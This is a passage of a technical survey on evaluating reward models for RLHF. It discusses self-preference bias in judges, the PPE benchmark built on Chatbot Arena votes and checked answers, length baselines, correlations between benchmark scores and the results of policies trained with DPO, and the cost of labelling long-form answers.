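| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Testing on responses from a single model can reverse the ranking of two judges. Claude was about 8 points more accurate than GPT-4o on pairs written by GPT-4o, but about 9 points less accurate on pairs it wrote itself. After adjusting for the difficulty of each set and the skill of each judge, judges were about 8 points less accurate on their own answers, with a 95% interval of roughly ±6 points.

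How the questions were chosen probably explains the direction. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that the generator sometimes got wrong, so they selected each model's weak points. RM-Bench's mathematics and code problems may disadvantage GPT-4o for the same reason. In *SILENCER*, by contrast, a model wrote questions on topics it chose and supplied the answers.

Some tests show hardly any effect. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered questions written by both models, and neither had a significant advantage on the questions it had written. However, the comparison covered only six fields of law, so it could easily have missed a small advantage.

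### An experiment that separates authors from labellers

Researchers would need to test every combination of several generators and several labellers to settle the question for reward models. They could give the same prompts to three generators from different families and ask each for responses of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Every generator's set would contain the same types of error, some planted and some natural. Three labellers, one from each generator's family, would label all the pairs. People would carefully check at least a sample of the pairs to provide reference labels.

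The judges would include one from each of the three families, some from unrelated families, and several sequence classifiers. An unrelated family gives a useful baseline. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator of personality traits and found that, relative to GPT models, the trait scores of Gemini models fell by 0.025 and those of Claude models rose by 0.016. These shifts are small, but their directions fit a bias towards the annotator's own family.

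The analysis could extend the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues to include the labeller:

accuracy = judge + generator + labeller + g (if the judge and generator are related) + l (if the judge and labeller are related)

With three related judges, three generators and 80% average accuracy, about 340 independent pairs per generator would be enough to measure g to within 3 points. Measuring l takes much less work, because the researchers would only have to compare the judges' existing choices with each set of labels.

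If l were large and g close to zero, test makers could keep a single generator and replace the model-written labels with planted errors, answer keys or human checks. If g were large, they would need several generators even if every label were correct. If g were larger at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000, tests on short responses would underestimate the problem.

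## Real user votes and naturally occurring errors

Test makers can avoid using a model to label responses or plant errors. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark whose labels come from Chatbot Arena users' votes and from answer keys. Every error in its data is one that a model made by itself. The researchers also trained policies with nine reward models and had users compare the results, an experiment that few other benchmarks include.

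### Votes and checked answers

The first of PPE's two data sets contains 16,038 votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for the better response. The votes cover 20 models, the newest from mid-2024, and 55% of the prompts are in English. The number of voters is unclear because the paper gives 6,120 both for this data set and for a later experiment with 12,190 votes, where that number fits the reported average of 1.99 votes per user.

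The second data set has 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), mathematics (MATH), short Python functions (MBPP-Plus) and requests with instructions that a program can check (IFEval). One of four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini) answered each prompt 32 times. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

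In the user votes, the two responses usually come from different models, so knowing which model wrote each response helps predict the label, as it does in sets pooled from many models. The second data set uses four models overall, but all 32 answers to a given prompt come from the same one, so any fixed bonus a reward model gives to that model's writing cancels out. The answers are not matched for length.

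### The objection to planted errors

Frick and colleagues object that altering a good response to make it bad biases the test, because the errors differ from those a reward model encounters in training. A natural mistake often carries through the rest of an answer, but an isolated planted one may contradict the text around it, so a reward model could detect it from the inconsistency alone.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models reject natural errors less reliably than errors written on request, which supports this objection. The objection is strongest when someone treats accuracy on planted errors as an estimate of accuracy in training. It matters less for comparing early and late errors, as the needle test does, because both are equally artificial.

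Natural errors are harder to interpret. A wrong solution can also be longer than the right one or explain less, so the researcher can't tell which difference the reward model responded to.

A large sample of natural answers also allows a test that pairs can't. For each N from 1 to 32, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of N answers and calculated how often the pick was correct. A larger set is more likely to include a correct answer, but also a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. The loss in accuracy from choosing among many candidates depended on which model wrote them. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward's picks were correct 56.5% of the time at the best N for each benchmark, but only 46.2% with all 32 candidates. With Llama's answers, accuracy fell much less, from 60.8% to 58.1%.

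### Always picking the longer response

PPE includes a baseline that scores responses by length alone. The table compares the accuracy (%) of this baseline with that of the best reward model on each type of data. It excludes general chat models used as judges.

| Data | Longer response | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 48 | 77 |
| MATH | 50 | 79 |
| GPQA | 48 | 59 |
| MBPP-Plus | 31 | 74 |
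| IFEval | 52 | 64 |
| Average of the five | 46 | 69 |
| User votes | 60 | 67 |

Preferring the longer answer doesn't help on the checked tasks, where it is right 46% of the time on average. Python code accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 50%, and the other four tasks average 49.5%. Length is a useful clue on the code, where always picking the shorter answer would be right about 69% of the time. Only one reward model in the published comparison, OffsetBias, does better than that. The researchers had told the generators to comment on each part of their code, partly to make the answers longer and more varied, so some of the difference in length may come from the comments.

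Always picking the longer response matches the user's vote 59.8% of the time, and five of the 13 reward models do worse. A reward model can score low on this test and still have real skill. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matches only 59.3% of the votes overall, but it matches 62.7% of those where the user preferred the shorter response, the highest figure of any reward model or judge.

Two reward models with similar overall accuracy can also handle length very differently. Starling-RM-34B gets 62.9% of all votes right and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 62.4%. When the shorter response won, Starling was right 39.2% of the time and Skywork 54.7%. If the shorter response won about 39% of the votes, as the length baseline implies, then Starling was right about 78% of the time when the longer response won, and Skywork about 67%. A developer who wants to avoid wordy policies would have good reason to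 choose Skywork, despite its slightly lower overall accuracy.

### The same reward models on four generators

Each prompt in the checked data has one generator, so the next table separates the results by generator. It gives the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
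|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.674 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.586 | 0.561 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.650 | 0.629 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.619 | 0.639 | 0.594 | 0.578 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| Length only | 0.487 | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.433 |

Athene-RM-70B ranks first of the 13 reward models on every generator's answers. The order of the other 12 can change a lot from one generator to another. Nemotron ranks second on Llama's answers and tenth on Haiku's, and OffsetBias does the reverse. Each figure covers about 640 prompts, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

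Across all 13 reward models, the correlation between results on two generators ranges from 0.69 (Llama and Haiku) to 0.92 (Gemma and GPT-4o mini). These correlations are high in large part because one reward model is very good and two are poor. Without those three, the correlation between the Llama and Haiku results is about −0.1, largely because of OffsetBias. A test with a single generator can apparently identify the best and worst reward models, but it may misrank the rest.

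Sharing a model family with the answer's writer doesn't explain the reversal, since OffsetBias is built on Llama 3 and did worst, relative to the other reward models, on Llama 3's answers. Length may contribute, because Haiku's longer answers were more often wrong and OffsetBias was designed to remove length bias. But Nemotron was the most accurate model on votes for shorter responses and still did badly on Haiku's answers. Code could also contribute if Haiku's code answers were unusually easy for OffsetBias to judge, since OffsetBias scored far higher than Nemotron on code (74% against 49%).

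The prompts also differ between columns. The researchers drew a separate random sample for each generator and then removed the prompts that were too easy or too hard for it, so some of the reversal could come from the prompts rather than from how each model writes. A test maker who switches generators and filters prompts this way would face the same combined effect.

### Nine policies compared by users

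To find out which scores predict training results, Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO nine times, each time using a different reward model to choose the preference pairs. They started with 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, and sampled 16 responses to each from the model before DPO. The chosen response was the one the reward model ranked highest. For the rejected response, they drew a rank at random for each prompt and used the same rank for all nine reward models.

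Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The table lists the results with three measures from PPE. "Order of models" is the rank correlation between the reward model's and the users' orderings of the 20 models in the vote data.

| Reward model | Votes (%) | Checked answers (%) | Order of models | Policy's Arena score |
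|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 60 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 63 | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 61 | 0.86 | 1172 |

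The untrained policy scored 1178. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which on the usual Arena scale means winning about 55% of comparisons against it. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained one, but each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so sampling error could explain those differences.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the policies' results. The figures in the table give correlations of 0.71 for accuracy on votes and 0.60 for accuracy on checked answers. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The paper also compares dozens of combinations of measure and task on the same nine policies, so the highest correlations are probably overestimates. One of these, 0.80, is for a measure that gives most weight to a reward model's weakest categories. This weighting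 is sensible because training can exploit any weakness, but nine policies are too few to confirm that it helps.

How well a reward model orders the 20 models has almost no relation to the training results (about −0.05 in the table). Skywork-Gemma-2-27B orders the models best but has the lowest accuracy on individual votes. This is possible because each of the 20 models contributes about 1,600 responses. Over that many responses, a slight tendency to give better models higher scores produces a correct order, even if most individual choices are little better than guesses. That tendency was no help in training, where all 16 candidates came from one policy. This directly supports comparing responses from the same model when testing reward models meant for training.

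Users' taste for long, heavily formatted answers explains only a little of the policies' gains. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and Markdown, the best policy's lead over the untrained one shrank from 38 points to 32, and the ranking of the nine policies hardly changed.

PPE's test votes, most of the training prompts and the final comparisons all come from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation shows that votes there predict later votes there. It might be lower for a policy used elsewhere, such as one that writes legal briefs or long reports.

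### The negative result for RewardBench

For the same nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' results. Frick and colleagues had chosen the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, so their scores span a narrow range. With nine data points, a correlation also has to be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The safest reading is that by 2024 RewardBench scores no longer distinguished between the best reward models, not that a higher score leads to a worse policy.

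RewardBench 2 suggests another reason why good scores might not lead to good policies. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it. The PPE experiment does not fit this pattern. Of its nine reward models, only Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B has a name that matches the policy's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 family, and the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained model. InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy.

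The training methods may account for the disagreement. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new responses as the policy changes. In the DPO experiment, it scored only responses that the policy had written before training. A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar text is less likely to do harm there, because the policy can't try new responses during training and learn from the ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The paper acknowledges that other training methods may need reward models with different properties.

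### Representative of what?

Frick and colleagues call constructed pairs unrepresentative of what reward models are given in training. A test can represent users' prompts, the outputs of the policy in training, or human writing, and it may represent one well and another badly. The votes in PPE compare responses to real prompts, but those responses come from 20 older models. The checked answers resemble what a reward model scores in best-of-N selection, but their prompts are exam questions and exercises.

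The policy's own outputs matter most to a developer choosing a reward model, because the reward model will have to compare them with each other. Prompts also matter because they determine which mistakes the policy makes. Human writing matters mainly if the reward model will compare it with model text, for example when the developer adds human-written answers to the candidates.

By this standard, neither a frontier model's long reports nor the Arena votes are ideal for testing a reward model that will train a small policy to write reports. The reports are the right length, but a different model wrote them, and most of the votes concern other tasks. A sample of the policy's own reports would be better than either, but someone would have to label them, and the sample would become outdated as training changed the policy. PPE is easy to update for short tasks because researchers can collect new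 votes at any time, or have a new model answer questions that already have answer keys.

### Votes for the shorter response

Real votes can also be used to test reward models' style preferences without the rewriting that complicates RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs from a 2025 release of Chatbot Arena votes. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown, but the user preferred the shorter one. The set includes only single-turn English conversations without code.

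The table compares five reward models' scores on this set with their hard accuracy on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the wrong response is more elaborate. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RM-Bench chat, hard | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5 | 22.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1 | 50.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5 | 34.1 |

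The average is low on both tests, so the tendency to prefer elaborate responses does not come only from GPT-4o's rewriting. But the reward models rank differently on the two tests. InternLM2-7B is second to last on RM-Bench's chat pairs and first on the real votes, possibly because RM-Bench's concise answers leave out most of the explanation, while the shorter response in a real pair may still be complete. Five reward models are too few to tell how well the tests agree in general.

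An accuracy below 50% on Arena-StyleConflict doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, because the researchers selected the pairs based on which response users voted for. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the longer response in every pair with such a difference in length. The best possible predictor of individual votes would always pick the longer response. It would be right 60% of the time across all these pairs but 0% of the time on a set containing only the votes for the shorter one. A rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100% on that set. To distinguish better judgement from a new preference for short text, a researcher needs a second set in which users chose the longer response.

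This matters for the paper's debiasing method, which raised average accuracy on the set from 32.8% to 50.8% by editing the reward models' final layer. The gain could come from a general shift towards shorter responses, although the researchers limited how much accuracy each edit could lose on ordinary preference data. They also trained policies with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B wrote 285 words on average instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its answers 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama 3.2 3B also wrote less (291 words against 318), with almost the same rating. For this reward model, the edit shortened answers without an apparent loss of quality, though the ratings came from a model rather than from users.

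### Experts and paragraph-length answers

Votes record what users like, and users may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues) instead used annotators with relevant training. The benchmark has 7,323 comparisons between answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (in English) and from exams (in Chinese). The annotators compared both answers in a pair with a reference answer and chose the one with more of the necessary information, or declared a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

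The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing ties.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 57.5 | 53.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.2) | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (v0.2) | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| o1-mini | 67.3 | 64.2 |

On the English questions, the two classifiers did about as well as counting shared words. That may understate their ability, because the researchers supplied the reference answer to every method. A general chat model can follow an instruction to compare two answers with a reference, but a classifier has probably had little training on such inputs.

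The longer answer was better in only 43% of the English pairs, whereas Arena users preferred the longer response about 60% of the time. Part of the difference is probably due to the experts' instructions, which focused on the facts needed to answer the question and let annotators disregard the rest. Forum users also wrote many of the English answers. Whether longer answers tend to be better thus depends on who writes them and who judges them, so a reward model whose preference for length suits one test will look biased on another.

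### Human answers rewritten by GPT-4o

*LFQA-E* divides its pairs into those with two human answers, two model answers, or one of each. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the model answers. On the Chinese questions, every method was less accurate on pairs of model answers, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy dropped by 14.2 points. On the English questions, the reward models' accuracy stayed fairly steady, while other methods did worse on pairs that included a model answer. This suggests that a test made of human answers can overstate how well some judges will do on a policy's outputs. However, Fan and colleagues deliberately chose two models of similar strength, so the model answers may have been closer in quality.

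The human answers aren't purely human either, because the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase and clean them. The students' exam answers were terse, and the forum answers contained web links and odd characters. The researchers checked 100 of the rewritten answers and found a new main point in only one. But a printed example, about why the environment in Guizhou Province is fragile, suggests larger changes. In English translation, the student's answer has 26 words and GPT-4o's version has 68. Where the student wrote "Serious soil erosion", GPT-4o added that the erosion had severely depleted the land. It also turned a note about poor transport into a claim about the difficulty of protecting the environment.

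In the additive model, this gives every human answer some of GPT-4o's author term and changes its length. Pairs of human answers become partly matched because both have passed through GPT-4o, while pairs of a human and a model answer become comparisons between GPT-4o's prose and an older model's. The set therefore can't show whether reward models favour model text over human text. To test this, the researchers would have to score the original answers too and compare the two sets of scores.

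### The cost of labelling long responses

The long-form answers in *LFQA-E* average 245 in length in English and 308 in Chinese, far below the needle test's shortest responses. The checked tasks in PPE are no closer to essays or reports. They include multiple-choice questions, which have a correct letter, and Python functions, which pass or fail tests. There is no such check for which of two 6,000-word reports is better organised.

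A large collection of votes may still contain too few long pairs. If both responses exceeded 1,000 tokens in 2% of PPE's votes, about 320 pairs would remain. That would be enough to measure one reward model's accuracy to within about 5 points, but too few to split by length, topic or author. The votes would also reflect the quality of the later pages only if users read both responses to the end.

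Expert labels would be more reliable, but they would take a lot of time. A comparison in *LFQA-E* took an annotator about seven minutes. If *LFQA-E* gives its English lengths in words and annotation time grows in proportion to length, a comparison between two 8,000-token responses would take nearly three hours. Labeling 260 pairs with two annotators each would then take about 1,500 hours in total. That is about as many independent pairs as the needle test has for each kind of error at that length. Planted errors take almost no work to label at any length, so they remain attractive despite the objection to them.

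A cheaper compromise would be to have experts check individual claims in a policy's own long responses. The researcher could sample several reports on the same prompt, find a claim on which they disagree, and have an expert decide which version is correct. The errors would be natural, and all the responses would come from the same policy. But the labels would cover only that claim, so the researcher would have to keep the rest of the text the same by copying the wrong version into the correct report, or the reverse. The edited pair would again contain an inserted error, but one the policy had actually made.
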